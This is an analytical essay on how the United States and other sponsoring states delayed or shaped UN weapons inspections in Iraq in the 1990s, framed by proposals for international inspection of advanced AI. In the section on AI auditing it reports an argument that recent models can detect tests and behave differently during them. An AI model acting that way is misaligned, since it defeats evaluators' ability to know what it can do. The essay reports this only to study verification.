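# Keeping international inspections independent of the diplomacy of powerful sponsoring states

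## How inspectors get access and what they need from states

In an international inspection, people working for an international body visit a place inside a state to check whether that state is keeping a promise or obeying an order. Most of the practice comes from arms control, where inspectors weigh nuclear material, read files, take swabs and question engineers, then report to the governments that sent them. An inspection body has no army or spy satellites and rarely has much money of its own, so at every stage it depends on a few powerful sponsoring states for votes, funds, staff and information, and for pressure when the inspected state refuses access. Sponsoring states also have allies, trade talks and wars to consider, and at times they have slowed or stopped inspections that they supported in public. How far rules can prevent this is an old question in arms control. Proposals for an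 international body to inspect the most advanced AI systems have raised it again, because the states whose support that body would need most are also home to the companies it would visit.

Most of the relevant experience comes from the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates and from Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

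The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of the stockpiles that member states declared, and they visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making new chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside the convention.

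The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 as a temporary body for a single country, Iraq, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. UNSCOM was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear inspections. The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus led it until 1997 and the Australian Richard Butler until mid-1999. The Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) at the end of 1999. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM had carried out more than 250 missions by the end of 1998, with more than a thousand people from over 40 countries on its teams.

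### Consent and compulsion

States let IAEA and OPCW inspectors in because they agreed to do so by treaty. Under the IAEA's statute, which Buchler quotes in a paper on the agency's work, inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the material concerned. This right extends only to what is under safeguards, and only as far as the inspectors' task requires.

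Before 1991, the IAEA inspected what Iraq had declared. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Ekéus recalls that those inspections detected none of the undeclared enrichment and reprocessing work that a special IAEA team uncovered after the Gulf War. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which lets the agency ask to see places a state has not declared.

Inspections depend on a state's consent, which it can refuse or later withdraw. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a study of AI governance that uses the IAEA as one of its cases, Rost (2026) points out that the Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can refuse the most intrusive inspections. Any party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement behind most safeguards, can also withdraw on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

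Iraq had much less choice in 1991, when it had just lost a war and was barred from exporting oil. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required it to accept "unconditionally" the destruction of its weapons under international supervision. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures, up to the use of force. The formal ceasefire took effect only once Iraq had notified the UN that it accepted, and the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming.

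An exchange of letters in May 1991 put the order into practice by giving UNSCOM the right to move around Iraq without advance notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, interview people, and take samples out of the country for analysis. But by August the Council was condemning Iraq for violations, and in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* it demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" for the inspectors.

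Compulsion of this sort needs the agreement of the Council's most powerful members. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. Resolution 687 passed by 12 votes to 1, with Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The vote against came from Cuba, which held a temporary seat and so had no veto. If the United States or the Soviet Union had voted against the resolution, it would have failed and UNSCOM would not have been created.

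Since the export ban would lapse only with the Council's agreement, any permanent member could in effect use its veto to keep it in place, whatever the inspectors reported. This gave Iraq a reason to doubt that cooperating would end the ban. Rost notes that the IAEA can enforce compliance only through the Council, where permanent members can also use the veto to block action against allies or partners.

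Ekéus's essay also explains why the Council gave UNSCOM the most sensitive power, that of sending inspectors to sites Iraq had not declared. The IAEA's Director General could send a team to such a site only if UNSCOM had designated it. Ekéus writes that the agency's decision-making bodies could not adapt to that kind of operation, and that the Council wanted its own subsidiary to carry the political responsibility for intruding on a sovereign state. As a result, the inspectors with the widest rights also answered most directly to the five permanent members.

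### One inspection from mandate to response

A nuclear inspection in Baghdad in September 1991 shows what inspectors need from states at each stage. The mandate was already in place, established by Resolution 687 in April, the letters in May and Resolution 707 in August. When a mandate is being negotiated, a sponsoring state contributes its vote and its diplomatic work on the text. It can withhold its vote or offer it only in exchange for narrower wording.

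Iraq had to declare its weapons and facilities, and UNSCOM could add any other location for inspection. During the September inspection, the President of the Council repeated that the Commission was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection. Governments therefore had no formal say in the choice of sites, but inspectors still needed information about where to look. Ekéus lists satellite imagery, photographs from U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and intelligence from governments among the sources UNSCOM and the IAEA used. A government that holds such information can pass it on late, share only part of it or withhold it.

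UNSCOM did not have to give notice of its inspections, but IAEA inspectors working under the Additional Protocol do. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes a minimum of 24 hours' notice for an undeclared location and two hours for certain visits at declared facilities, with less in exceptional circumstances. A day is enough time for a state to remove a carload of documents, though not to dismantle an enrichment plant.

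Notice of an inspection also goes through the inspected state's government. In the United States, according to the copy of the US Code at Counsel Stack, this kind of IAEA visit can happen only after the US government has given the owner or operator of the place written notice, so inspectors depend on the government to send it. Sponsoring states should keep planned visits secret. A government that lends staff or aircraft for a visit may well learn the destination early, and a leak would undo the surprise.

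Inspectors need people and transport to get into a country, and UNSCOM relied on governments for both. On 6 September 1991 Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use helicopters. It gave way only on the 24th, in a letter that the Security Council read as full acceptance of Resolution 707. Governments supplied the aircraft, much of the equipment and most of the experts. UNSCOM spent about $25–30 million a year in cash on running costs, and the United Nations puts the value of governments' in-kind contributions at roughly twice that. Governments could therefore withdraw about two thirds of the operation, measured by value.

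According to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, the inspectors at the site found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, the Iraqis would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in the car park. Other inspections rely on samples, which laboratories must analyse, or on interviews. UNMOVIC had standing arrangements with 11 laboratories around the world, as Trevor Findlay describes in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Interviews are harder to secure than documents or samples. In 2002 and 2003 Iraq opened every site UNMOVIC asked to see, but it obstructed the inspectors when they wanted to talk to scientists without an Iraqi official present.

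After a visit, inspectors depend on states to read their report, believe it and act on it. UNSCOM's chairman reported to the UN Security Council, and from 1996 did so in writing twice a year, with briefings in between. The IAEA's Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states and can refer a case to the Council. A sponsoring state cannot easily stop a report from reaching other governments, but it can decide that the findings require no action.

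In September 1991 the Council responded quickly. Its President threatened enforcement action by member states, and Iraq let the team leave with the documents. Ekéus attributes much of UNSCOM's results to this kind of backing from a united Council. He ran the operation, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it, and American interventions in UNSCOM's work complicate his picture of constant support. Findlay agrees with him about the results, writing that Iraq had largely disarmed while UNSCOM was at work.

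By contrast, Iran told the IAEA on 2 February 2026 that "acts of aggression" had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA 2026). In June the agency's Board adopted a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, expressing grave concern that inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared (IAEA 2026). The Board can censure a state and refer it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the state to admit inspectors, and any stronger step would have to avoid a veto in the Council.

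### Refusal, restraint and misuse

Inspections fail to take place for different reasons, which need different remedies. People who argue about inspections often confuse these causes, and headlines tend to be the same whoever was responsible.

The familiar problem is that the inspected state refuses entry, or admits inspectors and then obstructs them. Iraq did this in the 1991 car park standoff, and Iran has done it since 2025. The remedy depends on the sponsoring states, because only they can impose serious penalties for refusal.

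A sponsoring state can also restrain the inspectors. It may ask them to postpone a visit or drop a site, or it may be slow to provide aircraft and intelligence. The United States did this to UNSCOM while publicly calling for full access. Outsiders may never find out, because inspectors are not visibly refused entry to a site, and more pressure on the inspected state would not help. Rules on who decides that an inspection goes ahead might help, along with resources for carrying it out that no single government can withdraw.

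A sponsor can also use the inspectors for its own ends, typically by collecting intelligence under cover of their access. Allegations that this had happened badly damaged UNSCOM. According to Findlay, Iraq was tired of intrusive inspections and used the allegations as an excuse to expel first the American inspectors and then everyone else. The allegations could still have been partly true, and the Council took them seriously enough to design UNMOVIC differently. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had used staff on loan from governments (secondment). UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, also promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to the inspectors.

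These problems can make each other worse. If a sponsor misuses inspections, the inspected state has a reason to refuse access. A sponsor strong enough to overcome a refusal is also strong enough to restrain the inspectors. An inspection body that keeps its distance from intelligence services to avoid misuse may get less information from them about where to look. Solving one problem also doesn't solve the others. In early 2003 Iraq was not turning UNMOVIC away from any site, but the inspectors still had to leave because the United States and the United Kingdom had decided to invade.

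### What an AI inspector would look at

An AI auditor would want to see models, training records, data centres and staff. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. An auditor can run the model to test what it can do or, with deeper access, study the weights. Training records can show what data and how much computing power went into a model, and what the developer's own tests found. In a data centre, an auditor could count the chips and check what they are running, and staff can explain what the records leave out. Rost argues that the comparison with nuclear inspection fails at the testing stage. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test of a model can only show that it has an ability, not prove that it lacks one, and recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. By Rost's argument, even full access to weights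 and training logs would not fully establish what a model can do, though an auditor without that access would know less. As of October 2026, no treaty or Security Council order gives an international body the legal right to inspect any of these things worldwide. The European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act, but only as the regulator of its own market. The UK's AI Security Institute, a national body, tests models before release only when developers agree.

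## How Washington delayed UN inspections in Iraq that it publicly supported

UNSCOM's formal rights under Resolution 687, including the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, hardly changed between 1991 and 1998. But when Iraqi guards turned a team away, the inspectors could do little until Security Council members reacted, and the American reaction mattered most.

In July 1992, Iraq refused to let an UNSCOM team into its agriculture ministry. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who worked for UNSCOM from September 1991, described the episode to the American broadcaster PBS in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*. He said UNSCOM had good information that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in the ministry, and the team surrounded the building. By Ritter's account, the Security Council did nothing for days while the crowd outside grew to thousands. The team left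 after someone tried to stab an inspector through a car window. Some weeks later Iraq let another team in under a compromise, but by then the archive was gone.

### Missing support in 1996

UNSCOM's searches became more provocative after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. His defection exposed how much Iraq had hidden, and UNSCOM began to target the people hiding it. Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, explained in the Frontline interview *Richard Butler* that these people belonged to the same elite units that protected the president. A search for concealed documents was therefore likely to lead inspectors to the buildings Iraq least wanted foreigners to enter.

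In March 1996 Iraq delayed the first of these searches for hours before letting the inspectors in. In June it kept them out altogether. The fullest account of the American response is in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie 1998), a newsletter that campaigned for a harder line against Saddam Hussein. It gives no source for much of the story, so the account is a lead rather than an established fact.

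According to her, the inspectors surrounded a site that seemed to contain Scud missiles and turned to Washington for help. Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, tried to get the Council to declare Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire, which would have opened the way to using force. The White House thought she was moving too fast. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, told Ekéus, "Don't give us sweaty palms." Ekéus called off the team and went to Baghdad to negotiate.

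The agreement he reached there on 22 June set up a special procedure for "sensitive sites". Iraq promised access to them, and UNSCOM agreed to send in only a small group of inspectors, accompanied by a senior Iraqi official. This let the inspections continue but weakened them where Iraq was most likely to be hiding something. The people inside gained time while the inspectors waited for the official, and a handful of inspectors cannot search a large building quickly.

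Iraq blocked another search in mid-July. An unnamed source told Mylroie that some of those involved now wanted UNSCOM to leave blocked sites quickly and report the refusals, to build a case for a military strike. Ekéus disagreed because he had received no such support in June and saw no reason to expect it in July. He also thought UNSCOM had to visit a site for a genuine purpose and could not be seen to seek refusals.

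Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors are better documented than the conversations about them. Eisenstadt (1997) wrote in *Iraq and UNSCOM* that Iraq had persistently denied inspectors access to various sites over the year to January 1997. He called the American response a crucial test for Clinton's second-term foreign policy team.

### Requests to Butler

Albright, who became secretary of state at the start of that term, said in a March 1997 speech that the United States would keep economic sanctions on Iraq until Saddam Hussein was gone. This gave Iraq another reason to doubt that disarming would end the export ban. Ritter told Frontline that the speech was the beginning of the end for UNSCOM. Butler thought it mattered less, because the United States later joined the rest of the Council in promising to lift the oil embargo once Iraq had disarmed.

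Butler took over from Ekéus in July 1997 and made political judgements of his own before any of the reported American requests. By Ritter's account, during an inspection that September, Butler removed an office building of Iraq's Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment of weapons, from the list of sites because a visit would be too confrontational. He changed his mind after another inspector, the American biologist Diane Seaman, caught two men running away with briefcases containing the organisation's papers on biological work. He authorised a night visit, but armed guards stopped the convoy in the middle of Baghdad's presidential quarter.

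Iraq barred American inspectors from UNSCOM's teams at the end of October 1997. In late August 1998 Barton Gellman reported in *US `tried to halt weapons inspections'*, a story for the *Washington Post*, that senior American officials had intervened in UNSCOM's work at least six times since November 1997. By his account, Albright or another official tried each time to persuade Butler to withdraw orders for a surprise search or to remove a controversial inspector from Iraq, and succeeded in all but one case. Gellman's sources were unnamed Americans and diplomats.

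One of the cancelled searches was of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. According to Mylroie's summary of a later *Post* story, the United States asked Butler on 15 January 1998 to abort this search and pull Ritter out of Baghdad. Ritter confirms that he had to leave but explains it differently. He told Frontline that American officials had accused him of spying for Israel, and that he later learned of an FBI investigation into the charge. Both explanations could be true, but if Ritter is right about why he had to leave, fear of a crisis with Iraq was not the only reason for American interference.

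In public, the administration was arguing for unrestricted inspections. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes a 4 February letter in which Clinton told congressional leaders that UNSCOM had to continue until it could verify "with absolute certainty" that Iraq's weapons and equipment were gone. The United States had two aircraft carriers and nearly 30,000 troops in the region, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Downplaying the Iraqi Crisis*.

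UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan averted a strike by flying to Baghdad. On 23 February he and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, signed a memorandum that opened the eight "presidential sites" over which the crisis had arisen. Iraq had again conceded entry in exchange for conditions on how it took place. Diplomats would accompany the inspectors at these sites as observers, which would make visits slower to organise and harder to keep secret.

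In his article *Iraq*, Lake's successor, Sandy Berger (1998), promised that inspectors would now have "unrestricted, unconditional access to all suspect sites". Republicans in Congress complained that the agreement had weakened the inspections, while Albright and Butler defended it (Los Angeles Times, *Chief Arms Inspector Joins Albright in Defending Iraq Accord*). The early results were good. Arms Control Today reported that in the second week of March Iraq let inspectors into several sensitive places at short notice, including a ministry they had never visited, and that visits to the presidential sites followed.

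According to Mylroie's summary of the *Post*'s reporting, Berger and Albright pressed Butler to remove Ritter as leader of the March inspections, and Butler did so on 3 March. Other team leaders rebelled. Bill Richardson, Albright's successor as ambassador to the UN, then urged Butler to keep Ritter and got Clinton, who had known nothing about the dispute, to send Butler a message congratulating him on UNSCOM's work. The inspection went ahead. Of the six interventions Gellman reported, this was probably the only one that failed. In the same month, the United States and Britain withdrew an important form of intelligence support from UNSCOM.

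Butler has partly confirmed this story. When Frontline asked whether the US government had pressed him to remove Ritter, he answered "broadly, yes", and added that others had also raised concerns about Ritter. He said he decided on each inspection by asking whether it served the mandate, what it might find, how likely it was to succeed and whether he could justify it to the Council.

### Why a surprise search could start a war

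On 2 March 1998 the UN Security Council threatened Iraq with "the severest consequences" if it broke the Annan agreement. The United States had insisted on the phrase, and its officials talked about a "snap back" policy under which any violation would automatically bring military retaliation. They wanted to deter Iraq from shutting inspectors out, but the threat also gave Washington a strong reason to care when and where UNSCOM inspected.

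The better Butler's lead on a building used by Iraq's security services, the more likely Iraq was to refuse entry, because it had more to lose. Ritter told Frontline that once UNSCOM had high-quality information, it was heading for places where the Iraqis would stop it. After a refusal, the US president could bomb Iraq at a time that Butler had in effect chosen, perhaps without enough aircraft in the Gulf or allies behind him, or he could do nothing and reveal that the threat of force was empty. He could avoid both only if the search did not happen.

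Inspectors needed a firm promise to use force when Iraq obstructed them, but that promise also made the United States, their most important sponsor, nervous about their best searches. If Iraq blocked a search, the United States might have to go to war that week, so by choosing which buildings to visit, inspectors were also affecting a decision about war that they had no authority to make.

The administration reviewed its policy in the spring. Mylroie quotes a *Post* account in which a senior official said the administration had made a "conscious policy decision" to "take the trigger out of Butler's hands for going to war" by slowing down UNSCOM's most controversial work. According to the same account, the review found that the United States had lost too much diplomatic support to back intrusive searches with threats of force, and that the best it could do for now was to preserve agreement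 on economic sanctions. Mylroie is hostile to this policy, but Gellman's own August story also reported that by the summer the administration no longer stood by its commitment to back inspections with force.

American officials could instead have announced that an Iraqi refusal would no longer bring an automatic strike. Butler could then have continued his inspections without the risk of automatically setting one off. But the announcement would have weakened deterrence and been humiliating so soon after the February crisis. Privately asking Butler to hold back did the administration no public harm, at least until someone told a newspaper about the request.

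### The cancelled raids of July and August

The best-documented interventions concern two sites that UNSCOM planned to search in the summer of 1998. Gellman reported them on 14 August in *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* (1998). Starting in June, a few UNSCOM officials prepared surprise visits to both sites, where they hoped to find forbidden weapons components and documents on how Iraq hid them. They kept the plans from most of their colleagues.

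In late June Butler sent senior aides to Washington and London to brief officials on the targets, which gave both governments weeks to object. Formally, he answered to all members of the Security Council equally and gave none of them his operational plans, but an official told Gellman that it would be "suicide" to attempt such an inspection without informing UNSCOM's two main sponsors. The United States, for example, paid the whole cost of UNSCOM's U-2 flights, as Ritter told Sutterlin (1998) in *Scott Ritter*, an oral history interview for Yale University.

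Britain and the United States accepted that the decision was UNSCOM's but tried to change it. On 15 July Derek Plumbly, a senior Middle East official at the British Foreign Office, told Butler in New York that the time was not right for the raids. Iraq was still cooperating, at least ostensibly, on an agreed schedule of work. Soon afterwards Peter Burleigh, the second-ranking American diplomat at the UN, read Butler a long list of questions and concerns from prepared guidance. Burleigh repeated that the choice was UNSCOM's, but made clear that the United States did not support the plan. Butler cancelled the raids and prepared to try again in August, after talks in Baghdad.

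The talks went badly, and on 3 August Aziz announced that Iraq would answer no more questions about its weapons. The next day Butler informed the US government that he had authorised Ritter's team, already in Baghdad, to search both sites on the 6th. Albright asked to speak to him that day, and he took her call on a secure line at the American embassy in Bahrain. She told him it would be a big mistake to go ahead, because nobody had done the political preparation in the Security Council.

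Butler agreed to wait until 9 August and used the time to brief Council governments in New York. On Friday, 7 August, another senior American official called and urged him to have the team stand down, and he sent the team home that day.

The July and August cancellations did different kinds of damage. Iraq formally suspended inspections on 5 August, so Ritter's team would probably have been refused entry on the 6th. Calling off that visit deprived UNSCOM of a clear public refusal to take to the Council. In July Iraq was still admitting inspectors, and a surprise visit might have found something. The officials who spoke to Gellman considered these the most promising leads in years, but they were also angry about losing them. Ritter claimed that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, according to the Washington Institute. If he was right, a lead from June had little value by August.

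### Ritter's resignation and the denials

Ritter resigned on 26 August. His letter, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Profound New Deadlock in Iraq* (1998) quotes at length, mainly attacked the Security Council and Annan for letting Iraq get away with defiance. It mentioned the United States only as having backed them "at least implicitly". He was much more specific on NBC television on 30 August, when he said that Albright and Berger had repeatedly told Butler that his inspections were too confrontational. In a statement to the US Senate on 3 September, Ritter accused the administration's most senior officials, including Albright, of undermining UNSCOM through "interference and manipulation".

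Albright had already responded at a press conference on the day Gellman's first story appeared, saying, "I do not tell Chairman Butler what to do," according to *Albright Denies Allegations of US Interference with UNSCOM* (Morse, 1998), a report for the US government's information service. She said the United States fully supported UNSCOM's right to decide where, when and how to inspect, but she refused to discuss her conversations with Butler. The White House press secretary went further and denied that the United States had tried to stop inspections at all. By September, Albright and other officials were acknowledging talks with Butler about "timing and tactics", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation*.

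Butler told Gellman it would be "a very considerable distortion" to say that he had taken orders from Albright. No Council member had claimed to instruct him, he said, because their job was policy and his was operations. But when Gellman asked whether Albright had urged him not to proceed, Butler declined to answer, explaining that he would then also have to reveal what the Russian and French ambassadors had told him.

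Most of these denials are compatible with Gellman's reporting. In his account, American officials repeatedly said the decision was Butler's and then told him what they hoped he would decide. Albright and Butler denied that orders were given, which Gellman had not claimed, but neither denied on the record that she had advised him to wait. Only the press secretary's statement flatly contradicts the story.

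The count of six interventions is less certain. It comes from unnamed people, some of them angry about the cancelled searches, who may have blamed American pressure for some decisions that Butler would have made anyway. Butler told Frontline that he had turned down some of Ritter's proposals because they would not have worked and would have harmed UNSCOM politically. Ritter may not be an independent witness. The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq* describes him as the source of a stream of revelations in the *Post* and elsewhere. If he was one of Gellman's sources in August, his later testimony does not independently confirm the newspaper's story.

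Some of Ritter's claims are weak. He wrote in a book that Butler flew to Bahrain, met Albright and then cancelled an inspection, but Butler told Frontline that they did not meet. Gellman had reported a telephone call from the embassy in Bahrain, so Ritter seems to have been right that there was contact but wrong that there was a meeting. Ritter also claimed that Iraq had three nuclear devices complete except for their cores of fissile material, while the IAEA reported that October that it had found no sign of prohibited nuclear activity over the previous six months. Butler told the *New York Times* that Ritter's chronology was inaccurate, but did not say where.

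Despite these doubts, Albright's acknowledgement and Butler's confirmation of pressure over Ritter make it very likely that American officials repeatedly urged Butler to hold back. It is harder to tell how often they did so, and how often he would have held back anyway.

Albright privately defended her actions, telling associates that the administration only wanted to control the pace of the confrontation so that it came when the United States was best placed to win. Officials also feared that Iraq would use any new crisis to campaign for an end to sanctions. These are reasonable arguments for a delay of a few days, but they explain less well why the raids stayed cancelled, or why American forces in the region had fallen to one carrier and 19,000 troops by August, according to the Heritage Foundation. Gellman concluded that by the summer the administration was trying to avoid a confrontation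 indefinitely.

### Pressure from Russia, France and China

Three other permanent members, Russia, France and China, were pressing Butler for an end to the investigations and, with them, the sanctions. In July 1998 they argued in the Council that Iraq had satisfactorily dismantled its nuclear weapons programme, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Saddam May Leverage Lessons of Last Showdown*. A member of the French mission told the paper that Iraq had also met the Council's demands on missiles, leaving only chemical and biological weapons unresolved. Analysts noted that all three countries might profit from an early end to the embargo.

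In *Testimony of Scott Ritter*, Ritter (1998) told a House of Representatives committee in September that Butler was under pressure to define Iraq's remaining obligations so that the Council could close the chemical and missile files. UNSCOM would then have had to stop investigating how Iraq concealed weapons and leave its remaining suspicions to routine monitoring. Ritter did not name the governments applying the pressure.

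Some evidence supported the view that the work was nearly finished. UNSCOM reported in October 1998 that disarmament in the missile and chemical areas was "possibly near its end" if Iraq cooperated. But later that month a panel of experts concluded that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, which Iraq had always denied. An American laboratory had found traces of VX on warhead fragments. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Blocks UNSCOM Monitoring; Security Council Calls for Review* reported that French, Swiss and American laboratories found no VX in other samples, but did find chemicals that Iraq's account could not explain.

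In an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Butler said that the three governments were mainly worried about a world with a single superpower, and that their economic interests in the region reinforced their doubts about American policy. He was not a detached observer, because his relations with Russia in particular were very bad by then.

Once most permanent members no longer supported confronting Iraq, the United States would have had few allies if it used force, which made each potential Iraqi refusal more damaging to it. American officials therefore tried to make the dispute less of an American one. The deputy national security adviser, James Steinberg, said on 4 September that Washington wanted to make clear that Saddam was challenging "the entire international community".

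Five days later the Council suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions and offered Iraq a "comprehensive review" of its disarmament if it resumed cooperation. Iraq's supporters had hoped such a review would shorten the list of open questions and speed up the end of sanctions. The final terms the Council adopted on 30 October made no promise about the outcome and required full cooperation first. The next day Iraq announced an end to UNSCOM's monitoring as well.

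### Desert Fox

This time the United States prepared to strike. On 14 November Iraq backed down and promised full cooperation, and Clinton halted the attack, as Berger recalled in the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). Inspectors resumed work four days later. UNSCOM and the IAEA were to report to the Council on whether Iraq was keeping its promise.

On 9 December Iraq stopped inspectors from entering the Baghdad headquarters of the ruling Baath Party and demanded a written list of what they were looking for, according to IPS's *Iraq Again Obstructs UN Arms Inspectors* (1998). In reports delivered on 15 December, the IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work, but Butler said Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised, and listed withheld documents, new restrictions and blocked inspections, as the Arms Control Association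 summarised.

Clinton had decided to attack Iraq before Butler finished his report. The Irish Times' *Butler denies his UN report on Iraq served US war aims* reported that Butler visited the American mission to the UN four times on Monday 14 December. At about two o'clock on Tuesday afternoon, the White House chief of staff told congressional leaders that an attack would begin the next day. Butler finished his draft almost four hours later. Administration officials admitted that they had known in advance what language he would use and had tried to influence it "at the margins".

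Russia's ambassador, with Chinese support, accused Butler of writing his conclusions to suit American war plans. Ritter had complained in the summer that the United States was too timid, but in a press interview quoted by Edwards he called the December inspections "a set-up" to justify bombing. Butler replied that the report rested on his experts' work and "danced to no one's tune".

The timing shows that the Americans did not wait for the final text, but not that they dictated it. Iraq's obstruction was public knowledge, and a diplomat involved in the UN discussions said nothing in the report was a surprise, according to a news story archived by the Global Policy Forum. In the same story, William Cohen, the defence secretary, said the United States had been ready to act at any time in December but had chosen to wait for Butler's findings. But because Butler's main sponsor had asked to see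 and influence his wording, he could not easily persuade other governments that he was independent.

A senior official told reporters that week that "Butler is the trigger" for war. The administration had spent the spring and summer trying to keep him from having that role. In December, American forces were in place and officials knew when the report would come, so they could choose when to attack. They moved fast to strike before Iraqi forces dispersed and before Annan, Russia and France could again avert an attack through diplomacy.

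Butler ordered his inspectors out of Baghdad on the Tuesday night, before most Council members had received his report. American and British forces began bombing on Wednesday 16 December, in Operation Desert Fox. Butler told Scoblic that the attack still surprised him, since he had not known what Clinton would decide. The inspectors had left on Butler's order to escape the bombing, but newspapers later wrote that Saddam Hussein had expelled them, a mistake that the American media watchdog FAIR traced in the *Washington Post*'s pages. Butler himself told Frontline that Iraq "threw us out". After the bombing, Iraq refused to take the inspectors back, and UNSCOM never inspected there again.

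## Whether inspectors should be independent of diplomacy

In 1998, American officials told Butler that the choice of inspection sites was his, then tried to change his choices. Martin Indyk, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Middle East, defended them before a Senate subcommittee that September. According to the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United States Policy in Iraq* (1998), he said that UNSCOM could succeed only if it was independent and other governments could see that it was, and also that the administration had "sought to influence the pace" of UNSCOM's inspections. Whether these statements conflict depends on which decisions should belong to the inspectors.

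### Four kinds of independence

An inspection body can have independence over its mandate, its operations, its resources or enforcement, and it can have one kind without the others.

Independence over the mandate would let inspectors decide what to look for and how long to stay. UNSCOM did not have it, though it had some room to interpret the Security Council's text. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) describes how UNSCOM set up its own office for analysing intelligence although the American representative on the Council objected. In 1995 it added a unit to investigate concealment, and Russia objected. Even sympathetic insiders worried that UNSCOM was doing too much. Paul Hatt, a British defence official who was an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years, thought that under its last leadership it sometimes seemed to want to solve all of Iraq's problems, not just those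 in its charge. His paper *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) argues that inspectors should stick to their mission.

Operational independence means that inspectors choose where, when and with whom to inspect. UNSCOM had this on paper. It had very little independence over resources, which came mostly from governments, and no independence over enforcement, which would have let it decide what happens after a refusal or a violation.

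People who want independent inspectors usually mean operational independence. In 1998, the American promise to punish refusals of inspections made the inspectors' operational decisions hard to separate from enforcement.

### Why states give inspectors the choice

Tierney uses principal–agent theory to explain why powerful states let someone else decide where to look. Economists developed the theory to study owners and employees. A principal has the authority to make a decision and lets an agent make it, on conditions, but can always take that authority back. If the principal could not, Tierney would call the arrangement abdication rather than delegation.

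In 1991 neither the United States nor Iraq wanted to go on fighting. The United States would not accept a permanent ceasefire without checking that Iraq had given up its weapons. Iraq would not let American troops check, saying this would violate its sovereignty and allow them to spy. UN inspectors solved the problem because they were not American. Their independence from Washington therefore benefited the United States, even though it was also a concession.

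The inspectors' reports could also persuade other governments only if those governments believed that Washington could not dictate them. In late 2002, according to Tierney, the US government knew that it could not persuade reluctant Council members to authorise force unless the inspectors reported an Iraqi breach. It tried to influence the wording of the reports and largely failed.

Tierney also distinguishes between multiple principals and a collective principal. The US Congress and the president are multiple principals of an American agency, because each can reward or punish it without the other's consent. The Security Council is a collective principal. Its members have to agree on an instruction before it binds the inspectors, so the inspectors do not have to act on a complaint from the French or American ambassador alone. Tierney writes that whenever Russia or France objected to its methods,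 UNSCOM carried on until the Council as a whole told it otherwise.

The theory fits less well with Butler's decision to cancel the raids of July and August 1998 on American advice, since the Council had given him no instruction. The formal rules left him free to refuse, so they don't explain why he gave way. One likely reason is that UNSCOM could manage without French goodwill but not without American aircraft and intelligence. Another is that Butler shared Washington's aims and took its advice more seriously. In either case, his formal operational independence did not protect him from the influence of a sponsor he depended on for almost everything else.

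### The case for leaving sites to the inspectors

The argument for operational independence has three premises:

1. Delay makes a surprise search less valuable.
2. Sponsoring states want other things besides the facts.
3. A state that can stop any search can stop the one that matters.

If all three are true, sponsoring states should not choose the sites, or hold a veto over them.

Senator Sam Brownback, who chaired the September hearing, reminded Indyk of Ritter's testimony that UNSCOM's information about missile parts would be out of date very quickly. Inspectors may gain by waiting for better evidence when they are looking for something that can't be moved, such as a factory. Indyk argued that little was lost in July, because much the same searches were back on the schedule in August. But he also said he couldn't judge how quickly the information would become useless, since that was an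 operational question for Butler, and an official who can't judge that is badly placed to recommend a delay.

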